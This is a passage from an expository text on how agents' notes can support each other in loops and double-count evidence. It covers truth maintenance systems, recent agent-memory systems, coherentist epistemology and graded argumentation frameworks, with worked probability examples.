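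The labels can show only what the agent recorded. If its notes attribute the stories to two newspapers and leave out the analyst, the environments look independent. Labels can also grow very large. If a conclusion needs ten intermediate steps and each step has two alternative sources, its label contains 2¹⁰, or 1,024, environments. DeCoste (1991) presents a version called CATMS that can compress a whole label into a single assumption, which saves work when the system builds labels but adds work when it answers queries.

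### What an IN label leaves out

Neither system measures how strongly the evidence supports a belief. In the running example, one 3-to-1 report gives A a probability of 0.75, and three independent ones give it 0.96. A is labeled IN either way. If one of the three reports proves worthless, A should fall to 0.90, but its label doesn't change.

Well-founded labels therefore don't prevent double counting on their own. While the report stands, A and B are both correctly labelled IN, but an agent that stores confidences beside the labels can still feed B's confidence back into A. It could prevent this by letting support pass only from lower levels to higher ones, but this stricter stratification discards good evidence. When the report supports A and the e-mail supports B, both beliefs are at level 1, so neither may support the other, and the e-mail can't strengthen A.

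De Kleer's labels come closer to what a calculation of strength needs, because they show which assumptions the arguments share. With the earlier figures, 0.75 for the analyst and 0.9 for each journalist, the chance that at least one of the two arguments for A is sound is

0.75 × (1 − 0.1 × 0.1) = 0.74.

Treating the arguments as separate gives 0.89, because it counts the analyst twice. A could be true even if both arguments failed, so these figures are not the probability of A. They do show how the labels prevent the double count once the assumptions have probabilities, which de Kleer's system does not assign.

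### PACMI

In 2026, three papers with the same first author, Yiqi Wang of the University of Southern Queensland, applied dependency tracking to the notes of language-model agents. Truth maintenance systems get their justifications from the program that draws the inferences, but the links between written notes have to come from another source.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, place their system in the truth maintenance tradition but replace IN and OUT with four states. ACTIVE memories can support current decisions. NEEDS-VERIFICATION memories depend on something that has changed. HISTORICAL-ONLY memories are mainly for questions about the past, and SUPERSEDED memories contain a value that newer evidence has replaced. PACMI keeps the original text of every memory and uses the state to adjust the memory's search score. For a question about the present, the adjustment is +0.12 for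 ACTIVE, +0.04 for NEEDS-VERIFICATION, −0.10 for HISTORICAL-ONLY and −0.22 for SUPERSEDED.

When new evidence arrives, a language model identifies the memories that the evidence directly updates or contradicts. PACMI marks an updated memory SUPERSEDED and then follows the links leading out of it. A memory reached through a "supports" link becomes NEEDS-VERIFICATION, and one reached through a "used-by" link becomes HISTORICAL-ONLY. If several paths reach the same memory, it takes the state furthest from ACTIVE. Suppose an agent's hotel recommendation depends on a room being available, and the agent then learns that the hotel is full. The note about the room becomes SUPERSEDED, the claim that depends on it becomes NEEDS-VERIFICATION, and the booking decision becomes HISTORICAL-ONLY.

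The benchmark has 100 cases and 300 questions. Each case contains six memories and one new piece of evidence. Three of the memories form a chain, in which the first supports the second and the third uses the second. The other three should remain valid. Of the three questions for each case, one asks about the present, one asks about the past, and one wrongly assumes that the old fact still holds.

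PACMI made 3 errors, compared with 29 for the best alternative, a system modelled on the linked-note memory A-MEM. All of the difference came from questions with a false assumption, where most of PACMI's advantage seems to come from a separate step that checks questions for outdated assumptions. Without that step, errors on those 100 questions rose from 3 to 50. Without propagation along the links, errors on all 300 questions rose from 3 to 11, a difference that was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.057). Wang, Liu and colleagues point out that the answering model was given five memories at a time, which nearly always included the new evidence, so it often didn't need the propagated states. Propagation may matter more in a large store, but this benchmark can't show that.

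A more serious limitation is that annotators supplied the links. The experiment therefore tests what a system can do when it is given the correct dependencies, though identifying them may be the hardest part. Every chain also has the same shape, and every memory downstream of the changed fact should no longer be relied on. The experiment therefore wouldn't penalize a system that wrongly discards memories with other support.

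### PACMI's rule on a support loop

When the published rule is applied by hand to A and B, a correction that supersedes the report changes A to NEEDS-VERIFICATION, then B. The link from B back to A has no further effect, so the loop doesn't keep either memory ACTIVE. But both still get a small search bonus, only 0.08 below that of an ACTIVE memory, so an agent may well retrieve them together and treat each as support for the other.

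If the e-mail also supports B, PACMI still marks both beliefs for verification, because it doesn't check for remaining support. Doyle's procedure does, so it would keep both.

The rule does worst when new evidence directly contradicts a member of the loop. Suppose a bank statement shows that the firm has plenty of cash. PACMI doesn't let new evidence directly change a memory that another stored memory supports, on the assumption that propagation will handle the change. Every member of a support loop has such a supporter, so A and B both stay ACTIVE unless the statement also overturns the report. PACMI also skips its check for outdated assumptions when no memory is SUPERSEDED, so that check may not run either, and the agent would have to notice the conflict itself.

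Doyle's procedure rebuilds the affected beliefs from nothing, while PACMI starts with every memory ACTIVE and demotes those that a change can reach. So two notes that support each other but never had any evidence are OUT under Doyle's rule and ACTIVE under PACMI's.

### Links that a language model records

In *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) have a language model write down the links. Their system, Tether, is for agents that verify software, data and similar items before publishing them. When an agent records that an item passed, Tether also records the exact versions of everything that verdict depends on. Before the agent reads a verdict again, Tether searches the whole store for failures further up the chain. If it finds one, or if a newer version of anything in the chain exists, it shows the verdict as unsettled, and the agent can repeat the check.

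The researchers simulated long conversations in which, for example, an agent verifies a library and, many sessions later, a user mentions that a signing key the library depends on has been revoked. They compared Tether with the same memory without links. Of 1,364 items that should have failed because of a problem with something they depended on, the agent published 844 (62%) without the links and 4 (0.3%) with them. Tether also made 37% fewer checks than an agent that verified everything. Discarding every old verdict after any failure was just as safe but took 32% more checks than Tether.

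These results are stronger evidence for propagation than PACMI's, because the failure and the verdict were usually too far apart for the agent to see both. But the results depend on the model recording the links. In the main experiment, users stated each dependency in the same session as the verdict, and the model recovered nearly all of them. When users stated dependencies one verification session earlier, the model recovered 84%, and the agent published 9.4% of the items that should have failed. When users stated them two sessions later, those figures were 66% and 22.1%. Almost all the bad publications involved a missing link. A weaker model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, published 30% even under the easier conditions.

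Tether assumes that dependencies never form a loop, which is reasonable for software versions but not for beliefs. It also tells the model to record a pass only when the verification tool returns one, never from its own reasoning. Every passing verdict therefore starts with an observation, so two verdicts can't create each other. An agent that stores inferences can't rely on this safeguard.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not*, deal with inferences more directly. Their system, StateGraph, proposes links between notes and asks a language model whether a belief would still hold if the one supporting it were no longer valid. The link is strict if the answer is no, and weak if the supporting belief merely contributes to the other. When a premise fails, StateGraph withdraws a strictly dependent belief only if that belief has no independent support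 left, and its instructions exclude circular support. A weakly dependent belief with no other support becomes uncertain.

The researchers tested how well each system identified the beliefs that should be withdrawn in 50 benchmark cases. They scored the systems using F1, which combines the share of withdrawals that were correct with the share of necessary withdrawals that the system made. StateGraph scored 79.5%, compared with 64.3% for CUPMem, the best existing system. It led by 6.9 points when the affected belief was one step from the change and by 26.0 points at three or more steps. Without its search for other support, StateGraph wrongly withdrew 21.0% of sound beliefs, up from 5.2%. PACMI's benchmark couldn't detect this kind of error.

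The test is small, the researchers ran no significance tests, and they didn't record how many times they ran each system. StateGraph's initial search found only 62.5% of the true links. People may also disagree about which links exist. Two annotators agreed only moderately on the type of dependency in the cases they both labelled (a kappa of 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). StateGraph also uses the same language model to propose links, test them and assess whether other support is independent, so the model's results at one stage only weakly confirm its results at another.

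The table shows how each rule would treat A and B after the report is removed. The entries for the three newer systems come from applying their published rules by hand, and Tether wasn't designed for this use.

| System | Source of the links | No other evidence | E-mail still supports B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doyle's | The problem solver | Both OUT | Both IN |
| PACMI | Annotators | Both need verification | Both need verification |
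| Tether | A model, when it records a verdict | Both unsettled | Both unsettled |
| StateGraph | A model proposes and tests them | Both withdrawn, if the model spots the circle | Both kept, if the model accepts the e-mail as independent support |

StateGraph's rule is the closest to Doyle's, but a language model has to apply it correctly each time, and Wang, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that mutually supporting beliefs need separate testing. Even when the rule gives the right result, the agent still has to adjust its confidence. Confidence in A should be 0.85 with both the report and the e-mail, and 0.65 with the e-mail alone. StateGraph stores a confidence with each belief, but its rule leaves a belief that keeps some support "current", with no formula for how far the confidence should fall.

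## Agreeing witnesses and justification by mutual support

A truth maintenance system drops beliefs A and B once the report behind them is withdrawn, because it requires every belief to have support from outside the loop. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether justified belief requires this. Much of the argument concerns a group of unreliable witnesses who all tell the same story. How strongly their agreement supports the story depends on whether they are independent, and an agent needs to know the same about its notes.

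### The regress of reasons

Someone who believes that a firm is short of cash may cite a report as their reason. They then need a reason to trust the report, and a further reason to accept that one. Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2017), in *Fading Foundations*, trace this problem to the ancient Greek sceptics, who saw only three possible outcomes: the reasons go on for ever, they stop at one that has no reason behind it, or they come back to one already given. The sceptics concluded that nobody can justify a claim to knowledge.

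Foundationalists end the chain of justification at beliefs that need no support from other beliefs. They build the rest on these in levels, much as Doyle's system does, which makes the justification stratified. Descartes wanted the bottom level to be self-evident, but very few everyday beliefs follow from self-evident truths. Many later foundationalists don't require self-evidence. For example, the experience of seeing a tree may lend some support to the belief that a tree is there, even though that belief could be false.

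Coherentists hold that beliefs are justified by fitting together. The best-known defence is Laurence BonJour's *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985). For BonJour, a whole system of beliefs is justified if it is coherent enough, and a single belief is justified through its place in the system. His criteria for coherence include consistency, many strong inferential connections, no split into unrelated clusters, and few unexplained anomalies. This view differs from arguing in a circle, the sceptics' third outcome. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* explains, a coherentist can accept that someone who cites A for B and then B for A has given no reason for either. The coherentist rejects the idea that justification passes along a line from one belief to the next.

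A carefully plotted novel could meet these criteria. Two equally coherent systems can also contradict each other, so coherence alone seems a poor guide to the world. For this reason, most influential coherentists give a special role to beliefs close to experience. BonJour relies on "cognitively spontaneous" beliefs, which occur to a person without inference. This raises the question of whether such beliefs need some credibility of their own before their agreement can help justify them.

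### Lewis's witnesses

The philosopher C. I. Lewis described the test case in 1946: several witnesses, none of them very reliable, independently give the same account. Lewis argued that the account is probably true, because a witness who is wrong could have told any of a vast number of false stories, and several such witnesses are unlikely to tell the same one.

Suppose exactly one of 100 firms is short of cash, all are equally likely, and each witness names one firm. A witness has a 20% chance of knowing the answer and otherwise picks at random. The probability that a witness names a particular firm is 0.2 + 0.8/100 = 0.208 if that firm is the right one, and 0.8/100 = 0.008 if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 26, which raises the odds from 1/99 to 26/99, a probability of 0.21, so a single witness is probably wrong. If a second, independent witness names the same firm, the odds rise by another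 factor of 26 and the probability reaches 0.87.

| | One report | Two agreeing | Three agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent witnesses | 0.21 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Later witnesses copy the first | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Every witness guesses | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Agreement on a specific and unlikely story is very strong evidence, but only for someone who can almost rule out copying. If there is a 10% chance that the second witness copied the first, two agreeing reports bring the probability to only 0.41. Even a 1% chance limits it to 0.76. Independent witnesses would both name a given wrong firm only 64 times in a million, and a 1% chance of copying adds another 80, so false agreement becomes more than twice as likely.

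### Whether agreement can start from nothing

Lewis thought that agreement could have this effect only if each witness had some credibility to begin with. BonJour used the same example to argue that "no antecedent degree of warrant or credibility is required", as long as the witnesses are independent.

A single report doesn't change the 20% chance that the witness knows the answer, but an agreeing second report raises it to 84%. Agreement can therefore support both the reliability of the witnesses and the truth of their story, but only because they had a 20% chance of knowing the answer at the start. If they were certain to be guessing, even a striking agreement would be a coincidence.

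Michael Huemer proved a version of this point in 1997, and Erik Olsson, who also wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, gave a more general proof in 2002. The proof needs two assumptions about a pair of reports that A is true:

- The reports are independent given A and given its negation.
- Either report on its own leaves the probability of A unchanged.

The first assumption allows the reports' likelihood ratios to be multiplied, and the second makes each ratio 1. Their product is also 1, so the two reports together don't change the probability of A. If each report favours A even slightly, multiplying the ratios makes two agreeing reports favour it more than one does. So coherence can amplify credibility only where some already exists, a position known as weak foundationalism.

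Defenders of BonJour have questioned both assumptions. William Roche suggests that, for BonJour, a witness without credibility is one whose report brings the probability of A to 0.5, whatever it was before. But a report that raises the probability of A from 0.01 to 0.5 has a likelihood ratio of 99, so it is far from worthless as evidence.

Huemer has since rejected his own proof. He now proposes that a report lacks credibility if it leaves the probability of A unchanged when the other witness doesn't back it up, and he adopts a different definition of independence. Under these definitions, agreement can raise the probability of A even though neither witness has credibility. But they also imply that one report raises the probability of A before anyone has heard from the second witness, because the second witness might agree. I think it is a stretch to say such a report has no credibility.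 BonJour himself gradually moved away from coherentism.

### Whether more coherence means more truth

A weak foundationalist may still hope that, among reports with some credibility, the more coherent ones are more likely to be true. Peter Klein and Ted Warfield denied this in 1994. Adding a claim that explains the others can make a set of claims more coherent, but it can't make the set more probable.

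The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the argument with an animal called Tweety. Jane reports that Tweety is a bird, and Carl reports that Tweety can't fly. These two claims fit together badly. Then Rick reports that Tweety is a penguin. The three claims fit together well, but the probability that all three are true is lower than the probability that the first two are.

This argument leaves out the evidence that the reports provide. Suppose that Tweety has a 1% chance of being a penguin, a 1% chance of being some other flightless bird, a 49% chance of being a bird that flies, and a 49% chance of being a flightless animal that isn't a bird. Each report has a likelihood ratio of 10. Before anyone speaks, the joint probability is 0.02 for Jane's and Carl's claims and 0.01 for all three claims. It rises to 0.17 for the two claims once Jane and Carl have spoken, and to 0.48 for all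 three once Rick has spoken too. Luc Bovens and Olsson made this reply in 2002 with a different example.

A fair test of coherence must therefore include the reports and compare witnesses who are independent and equally reliable. It also needs a measure of coherence. One measure divides the probability that all the claims are true by the probability that at least one is. Another, from Tomoji Shogenji, divides the probability that all the claims are true by what it would be if they were unrelated. For A and B, with their usual 0.8-to-0.2 link and no evidence, the first measure gives 0.4/0.6 = 0.67 and the second gives 0.4/0.25 = 1.6. The 3-to-1 report on A raises the first to 0.75 and lowers the second to 1.23, so it makes A and B more coherent by the first measure but less coherent by the second.

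According to a theorem that first appeared in 2003, no choice of measure will solve the problem. Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, show that four assumptions can't all be true:

- Coherence applies to sets of claims of any size.
- Any two sets can be ranked by coherence, and the rankings are consistent with one another.
- The coherence of a set depends only on the probabilities of its claims and their combinations.
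- Other things being equal, the more coherent a reported set is, the more probable it is.

For a set of three claims, let a₀ be the prior probability that none is false, a₁ the prior probability that exactly one is false, and so on. Let L be the likelihood ratio of each report. A false claim requires a mistaken report, which is 1/L times as probable as a correct one. After all three reports,

probability that all are true = a₀ / (a₀ + a₁/L + a₂/L² + a₃/L³).

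Bovens and Hartmann apply this to two sets:

| | None false | One false | Two false | All false | All true after reports, L = 2 | All true after reports, L = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.17 | 0.61 |
| Second set | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.65 |

When the witnesses are fairly reliable, the main risk is a single wrong report, which counts more heavily against the first set. Two wrong reports become a serious possibility when the witnesses are less reliable, and this counts heavily against the second set. The ranking of the two sets therefore depends on the witnesses' reliability. A measure based on the claims alone can't take that into account, so whichever set it ranks higher, it will be wrong for one value of L.

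Both sets start with the same probability of being entirely true, so a difference in initial plausibility doesn't explain the reversal. For sets of two claims, Bovens and Hartmann find that holding this probability fixed does remove the conflict. They consider the second assumption the weakest, since there may be no answer to which of two complicated sets is more coherent. *Solving the Riddle of Coherence* develops this idea, defining coherence by how much it raises confidence in reports from independent, partly reliable sources.

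Olsson's theorem of 2005 needs only two witnesses who say the same thing. The 100 firms can be replaced by 2 or by 10 to show how it works:

| Chance that each witness knows | Both name the same one of 2 firms | Both name the same one of 10 firms |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.93 |

With more firms, guessers are less likely to agree, but any particular firm is also less likely to be the right one. How often the witnesses know the answer determines which effect is larger. A measure that gives the two agreements different degrees of coherence must therefore rank them incorrectly in one row. Olsson concludes that no measure can both distinguish between such cases and guarantee that more coherence means a higher probability of truth. His argument doesn't apply to the first measure above, because that measure gives every case of complete agreement a score of 1, but Bovens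 and Hartmann's theorem still applies to it.

An agent therefore can't adjust its confidence using only a coherence score calculated from the content of its notes. It also has to know how reliable the sources are and whether they are independent.

### Answers from coherentists

Some coherentists object that the theorems don't hold enough fixed. Olsson, for example, lets the prior probability of the claim vary. But if enough is held fixed, coherence leads to truth by definition. Others accept a weaker connection between coherence and truth. In Staffan Angere's computer simulations, higher coherence usually came with higher probability, for almost all the established measures of coherence. Incoherence can be useful too, since a clash between beliefs is often a good reason to reconsider them.

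A more radical answer is to give up the probabilistic framework. Ted Poston argues that the proof against BonJour depends on that framework and doesn't apply to Paul Thagard's theory of explanatory coherence. In Thagard's theory, a hypothesis coheres with what it explains, and hypotheses cohere if they explain something together. Claims conflict if they contradict each other or offer unconnected explanations of the same thing. The task is to accept or reject each claim so that, as far as possible, coherent pairs are accepted or rejected together and only one claim in each conflicting pair is accepted.

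Thagard's program ECHO assesses claims together, using a network in which coherent claims activate each other and conflicting claims suppress each other. No claim has to be justified before the others. *Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction* compares five algorithms for the task and argues that this account of coherence overcomes the objection that mutual support is circular.

If A and B cohere and there is no report, accepting both satisfies the constraint between them, but so does rejecting both. Thagard's theory therefore needs another basis for choosing, and one of its principles gives descriptions of observations some acceptability of their own, which makes the theory a form of weak foundationalism. None of its seven principles deals with observations that share a source, so if an agent entered a copied report as a second observation, the copy would count as further support for A. In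 *Probabilistic Networks and Explanatory Coherence*, Thagard argues that ECHO handles Pearl's main examples naturally. But ECHO's activation levels aren't probabilities, so they can't show whether an agent is as confident as its evidence warrants.

Susan Haack takes a middle position, which she calls foundherentism, and compares justification to solving a crossword. The clues stand for experience, and the filled-in entries stand for other beliefs. An entry can gain support from both its clue and the entries that cross it. Haack adds that the crossing entries must be secure independently of the entry in question. If a solver is sure of 9 across only because it fits 4 down, 9 across is no reason to be surer of 4 down. Pearl's rule for messages also excludes this kind of support. In the running example, B is like an entry without a clue until the supplier's e-mail arrives.

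### Chains and loops with definite probabilities

Atkinson and Peijnenburg argue, against the sceptics, that reasons which never end or which form a loop can support a claim if reasons only make claims more probable. Suppose that every claim in a chain has a probability of 0.9 if the next claim is true and 0.3 if it is false. Each link then passes on six tenths of any change in probability. Over ten links, changing the last claim from certainly false to certainly true raises the probability of the first by only 0.006. Atkinson and Peijnenburg call this shrinking influence "fading foundations". In an endless chain, the influence of distant claims shrinks to nothing, and the first claim has a probability of exactly 0.75.

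Claims that support each other in a loop can have definite probabilities too. In one of Atkinson and Peijnenburg's examples, a man called Peter is more likely to have read parts of Kant's *Critique of Pure Reason* if he is a philosopher, more likely to be a philosopher if he knows that Kant defended the synthetic a priori, and more likely to know that if he has read parts of the *Critique*. With the conditional probabilities they choose, the three claims have probabilities of 0.711, 0.679 and 0.684.

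The same method gives the correct answer for A and B. After the report, A has a probability of 0.923 if B is true and 0.429 if B is false, so

P(A) = 0.923 × P(B) + 0.429 × (1 − P(B))

P(B) = 0.8 × P(A) + 0.2 × (1 − P(A)).

The only solution is 0.75 for A and 0.65 for B. An agent can repeat this loop any number of times without becoming overconfident. If it starts by mistake with A at 0.95, that figure falls to 0.81 after one lap, 0.77 after two and 0.755 after three. It recalculates A from B on each lap, whereas the agent that became nearly certain of A added B's support to its existing confidence every time.

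A loop of two beliefs involves four conditional probabilities, but an agent can choose only three of them freely. If it writes down all four in separate notes, it may therefore record numbers that can't all be right.

These results show that a loop of support can be mathematically sound, but not that the beliefs in it are justified. Without the report, the equations for A and B give each a probability of 0.50, which is well defined but no reason to believe either. If A and B each guaranteed the other, the equations would require only that their probabilities be equal, and any shared value would satisfy them. The conditional probabilities also need a source. Atkinson and Peijnenburg think a network of beliefs connects to the world through these probabilities, and they don't mind if others call this foundationalism.

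### Bootstrapping and No Feedback

A related dispute concerns a driver who never checks her fuel gauge against the tank. When the gauge reads "full", she believes that the tank is full and notes that the gauge was right. After many such readings, she concludes that the gauge is reliable. Philosophers call this bootstrapping. Briesen discusses it in *Reliabilism, Bootstrapping, and Epistemic Circularity* as a problem for reliabilism, which holds roughly that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Critics often argue that reliabilism can't rule out such reasoning.

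Suppose a driver's fuel tank is full half the time, and she thinks there is an 80% chance that the gauge is always right and a 20% chance that it reads "full" or "not full" at random. If she looks in the tank on ten occasions and finds the gauge right each time, she should raise the 80% to 99.98%. If she reads the gauge ten times without looking in the tank, she should stay at 80%, because a random gauge is just as likely to produce those readings. She would be wrong to trust the gauge more because it agrees with beliefs she got from it. An agent makes the same mistake if it rates a website as reliable because the website agrees with notes the agent took from it.

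In 2010, Jonathan Weisberg proposed a principle called No Feedback to block such reasoning. Suppose someone draws intermediate conclusions from a set of premises, then uses those conclusions to argue for a further conclusion. Under No Feedback, the argument fails if it depends on making the further conclusion more probable than the premises alone make it.

In the running example, No Feedback rules out the looping agent's step from 0.75 to 0.81, because the report alone supports A only to 0.75. Once the e-mail arrives, the principle allows A to rise to 0.85, the value the report and e-mail together support. No Feedback therefore keeps evidence that a strict arrangement in levels would discard. However, an agent can apply the principle only if it knows the lineage of its beliefs.

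Douven and Kelp dispute the principle in *Proper bootstrapping*, arguing that Weisberg rejects too much and that more modest restrictions are enough. Cohen (2025), in *Perfect-Recall and Bootstrapping Reasoning*, traces one defect in bootstrapping to a misuse of the assumption that reasoners remember everything they have learned.

### What the two sides dispute

If a group of an agent's notes fit together well but no observation supports them, a foundationalist would tell the agent to reject them, while a pure coherentist might tell it to keep them if they belonged to a large and coherent system. Better records won't settle this disagreement, because it is about what justifies a belief.

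Neither side has to accept the step from 0.75 to 0.81. Both Lewis and BonJour require independent witnesses, and B is not an independent witness to A if the agent inferred it from A. Nor is B spontaneous in BonJour's sense. The 0.8-to-0.2 link already expresses how well A and B fit together, and 0.75 is consistent with that link, so a coherentist need not raise the figure to account for their fit. Both sides can accept leaving out copies and support that returns to the belief it came from.

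The link itself is harder to classify. If the agent estimated it from the records of many firms, a foundationalist should be satisfied. If the agent adopted it because it fitted other notes, the two sides may disagree about whether that justifies it. But if the agent relied on the link to write those notes, their agreement with it is not evidence on either view.

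## Argument graphs in which arguments support each other

An agent's notes can also contradict each other. A bank statement may count against a report that a firm is short of cash, and the agent may later record an objection that the statement is out of date. Formal argumentation, a branch of AI research, represents such a dispute as a graph and provides rules for deciding which arguments to accept.

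### Arguments and attacks

Phan Minh Dung introduced the standard framework in 1995. Its nodes are arguments and its arrows are attacks, and its rules take no account of what the arguments are about. A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks another. It defends an argument if it attacks everything that attacks that argument. Dung proposed several ways to choose which arguments stand, including these:

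- **Grounded:** start with an empty set, add every argument that the current set defends, and repeat until nothing changes.
- **Preferred:** choose a conflict-free set that defends all its members and isn't part of a larger set that does the same.
- **Stable:** choose a conflict-free set that attacks every argument outside it.

Suppose a retraction attacks the report, and proof that the retraction was forged attacks the retraction. Nothing attacks the proof, so it enters the grounded set first. The proof defends the report by attacking the retraction, so the report enters next. The preferred and stable methods give the same set of two arguments.

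The methods can give different results when attacks form a ring. Suppose argument A is the belief that the firm is short of cash, and argument B is the belief that it is paying suppliers late. X attacks B, B attacks Y, Y attacks A, and A attacks X. A and B then defend each other, so together they form a preferred set that is also stable. So do X and Y. The grounded set is empty because every argument has an attacker, which leaves the grounded method no argument to start from. Arguments can therefore support each other even without support links. The grounded method prevents this in the same way as Doyle's labels, by starting with nothing accepted and building up from there.

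### Adding support links

In 2005, Claudette Cayrol and Marie-Christine Lagasquie-Schiex added a second kind of arrow, for support, and called the result a bipolar framework. But an argument in their framework still stands unless something attacks it. Suppose the report supports A, and A and B support each other. If the agent deletes the report, nothing attacks A or B, so both stand, as they would even if neither supported the other.

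Support matters in this framework mainly because an attack on a supporter is also an indirect attack on whatever it supports. If the agent keeps the report and adds a retraction that attacks it, the retraction indirectly attacks A and then B, so the agent rejects both. It wrongly does this even when the supplier's e-mail independently supports B, because the e-mail doesn't attack the retraction. Deleting the report instead gives the wrong result when there is no e-mail.

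### Support that has to start from evidence

Nir Oren and Timothy Norman proposed a remedy in 2008. They add a special node that stands for evidence from outside the graph. An argument has evidential support if this node supports it directly, or if it has supporters whose own evidential support doesn't pass through that argument. An attack counts only if the attacking argument has evidential support. For A and B, this gives the same results as Doyle's procedure. Once the report is gone, both stand if the e-mail supports B, and neither stands otherwise.

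Farid Nouioua and Vincent Risch interpret support as necessity, so if B supports A, A can't stand without B. This suits a conclusion that needs all its premises, but not the running example, where A should survive if either the report or B does. A later version allows an argument to require at least one member of a group. A then requires the report or B, and B requires A or the e-mail. The accepted arguments must also fit in an order where earlier ones meet each argument's requirements, which excludes circular support.

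Abstract dialectical frameworks, which Gerhard Brewka and Stefan Woltran introduced in 2010, replace the two kinds of arrow with a logical condition for each argument. A's condition is "the report or B", and B's is "A or the e-mail". The grounded reading starts with every argument undecided. It accepts or rejects an argument only if its condition has the same truth value however the undecided arguments turn out. Without the report or the e-mail, neither condition can be settled, so A and B remain undecided. The stable reading rejects both.

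| Framework | Report deleted, no other evidence | Report deleted, e-mail supports B |
|---|---|---|
| Bipolar | Both stand | Both stand |
| Evidential support | Neither stands | Both stand |
| Necessary support, with groups | Neither stands | Both stand |
| Abstract dialectical, grounded | Both undecided | Both stand |

Like Doyle's labels, these frameworks don't measure how strong the support is, so ten copies of the report have the same effect as one.

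### Arguments with strengths

Graded frameworks give each argument a base score between 0 and 1, which is its strength before any other argument is considered. A formula then uses the attacks and supports to compute a final strength. *Argumentation for Common Ground* (2026) describes DF-QuAD and quadratic energy as two of the most popular formulas.

DF-QuAD first combines the strengths of an argument's supporters, s₁, s₂ and so on, into a single number S, and does the same for its attackers:

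S = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…

T = 1 − (1 − t₁)(1 − t₂)…

It then moves the argument's strength up or down from the base score:

strength = base + (1 − base) × (S − T) if S is at least T

strength = base − base × (T − S) if T is larger.

Suppose A, B and the report each have a base score of 0.5, the report supports A, and A supports B. The report has no supporters or attackers, so its strength stays at 0.5. Under DF-QuAD, A rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, and B rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.875. B ends up stronger than A, although A is its only support. In probability terms, 0.5 expresses ignorance about B, and B should reach only 0.65. DF-QuAD treats the 0.5 as strength B already has and adds A's support to it.

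Now let B support A as well. A has two supporters, so its next strength is

1 − 0.5 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.875) = 0.97,

which raises B to 0.98. Another lap takes both above 0.99, and they converge to exactly 1. The report isn't even necessary. Any two arguments that support each other converge to 1 under DF-QuAD if either has a base score above zero and nothing attacks them.

Quadratic energy is less extreme. It adds the supporters' strengths and subtracts the attackers' to get a total E. If E is positive, the argument's strength moves a fraction E²/(1 + E²) of the way from its base score to 1. If E is negative, it moves the same fraction of the way to 0.

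| Links, with base scores of 0.5 | DF-QuAD: A | DF-QuAD: B | Quadratic energy: A | Quadratic energy: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report supports A, A supports B | 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| The same, and B supports A | 1 | 1 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| A and B support each other, no report | 1 | 1 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

A loop can also outweigh real evidence. Suppose a bank statement of strength 0.5 attacks A, and there is no report. Under DF-QuAD, A should fall to 0.25, but if A and B support each other, it settles at 0.67. An agent that accepts anything above 0.5 would then accept A even though the only evidence it has is against A.

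Shared sources cause a different problem. In *Modular Semantics and Characteristics for Bipolar Weighted Argumentation Graphs*, Mossakowski and Neuhaus (2018) make it a basic requirement that an argument's strength depend only on its base score and the strengths of its direct supporters and attackers. This makes results easier to understand, because a reader can check one argument without working through the whole graph. But it means two reports of equal strength must have the same effect whether they come from one analyst or two. With DF-QuAD and base scores of 0.5, one report supporting an argument A raises its strength to 0.75, an exact copy of the report raises it to 0.875, and a second copy raises it to 0.94.

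### What convergence guarantees

On a graph without loops, the calculation always reaches a definite answer. *Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Graphs* (2024) notes that this takes time proportional to the size of the graph. With loops, the strengths may never settle. For example, if two arguments with base scores of 1 attack each other, DF-QuAD reduces both strengths to 0 on the first update. An attacker of strength 0 has no effect, so both return to 1 on the next update, and the cycle repeats forever.

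Mossakowski and Neuhaus prove that quadratic energy converges if no argument has more than one incoming link, and give an example in which arguments have two and it does not converge. They also prove that no well-behaved formula that adds up strengths, as quadratic energy does, can converge on every graph.

Nico Potyka's continuous version of quadratic energy changes all the strengths gradually instead of in jumps. According to *A Tutorial for Weighted Bipolar Argumentation with Continuous Dynamical Systems* (2018), it converged on many graphs with loops in an experiment on 3,000 random graphs, some with thousands of arguments. The tutorial does not prove that it always converges. *Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation* (2026) still allows a strength to be undefined, because the procedure can fail to converge.

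These results address whether there is an answer, not whether it counts each piece of evidence once. A graph that contains only support links always converges under both formulas because, starting from the base scores, each update can only raise the strengths, and none can exceed 1. In belief propagation, oscillation is sometimes a sign that the results are unreliable, but that sign is missing in a loop of pure support because the strengths never oscillate.

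Mossakowski and Neuhaus also designed three formulas that converge on every graph. These formulas count only an argument's strongest supporter and its strongest attacker. An exact copy of a report then adds nothing, but neither does an independent report of the same strength. The loop also remains a problem, because under one of the formulas, max Euler-based, A and B still raise each other from 0.50 to 0.61 without any evidence.

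### Belief Graphs with Reasoning Zones

Nikooroo and Engel (2025), in *Belief Graphs with Reasoning Zones*, guarantee convergence in a different way. Their system gives each belief a prior based on how credible its source is, then repeatedly updates its confidence:

confidence = (1 − α) × prior + α × (support − η × contradiction).

Support and contradiction are weighted sums of the confidence in linked beliefs. α, between 0 and 1, sets the influence of the links, and η sets the penalty for contradiction. The system keeps every result between 0 and 1. Nikooroo and Engel prove that if α times a measure of the links' combined strength is below 1, each update shrinks the difference between any two starting points, so every starting point leads to the same answer.

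Suppose A has a prior of 0.75 from the report, B has a prior of 0, and α is 0.6, the paper's default. Without support from B, A has a confidence of 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30. If A and B support each other with links of weight 1, the equations are

A = 0.30 + 0.6 × B

B = 0.6 × A.

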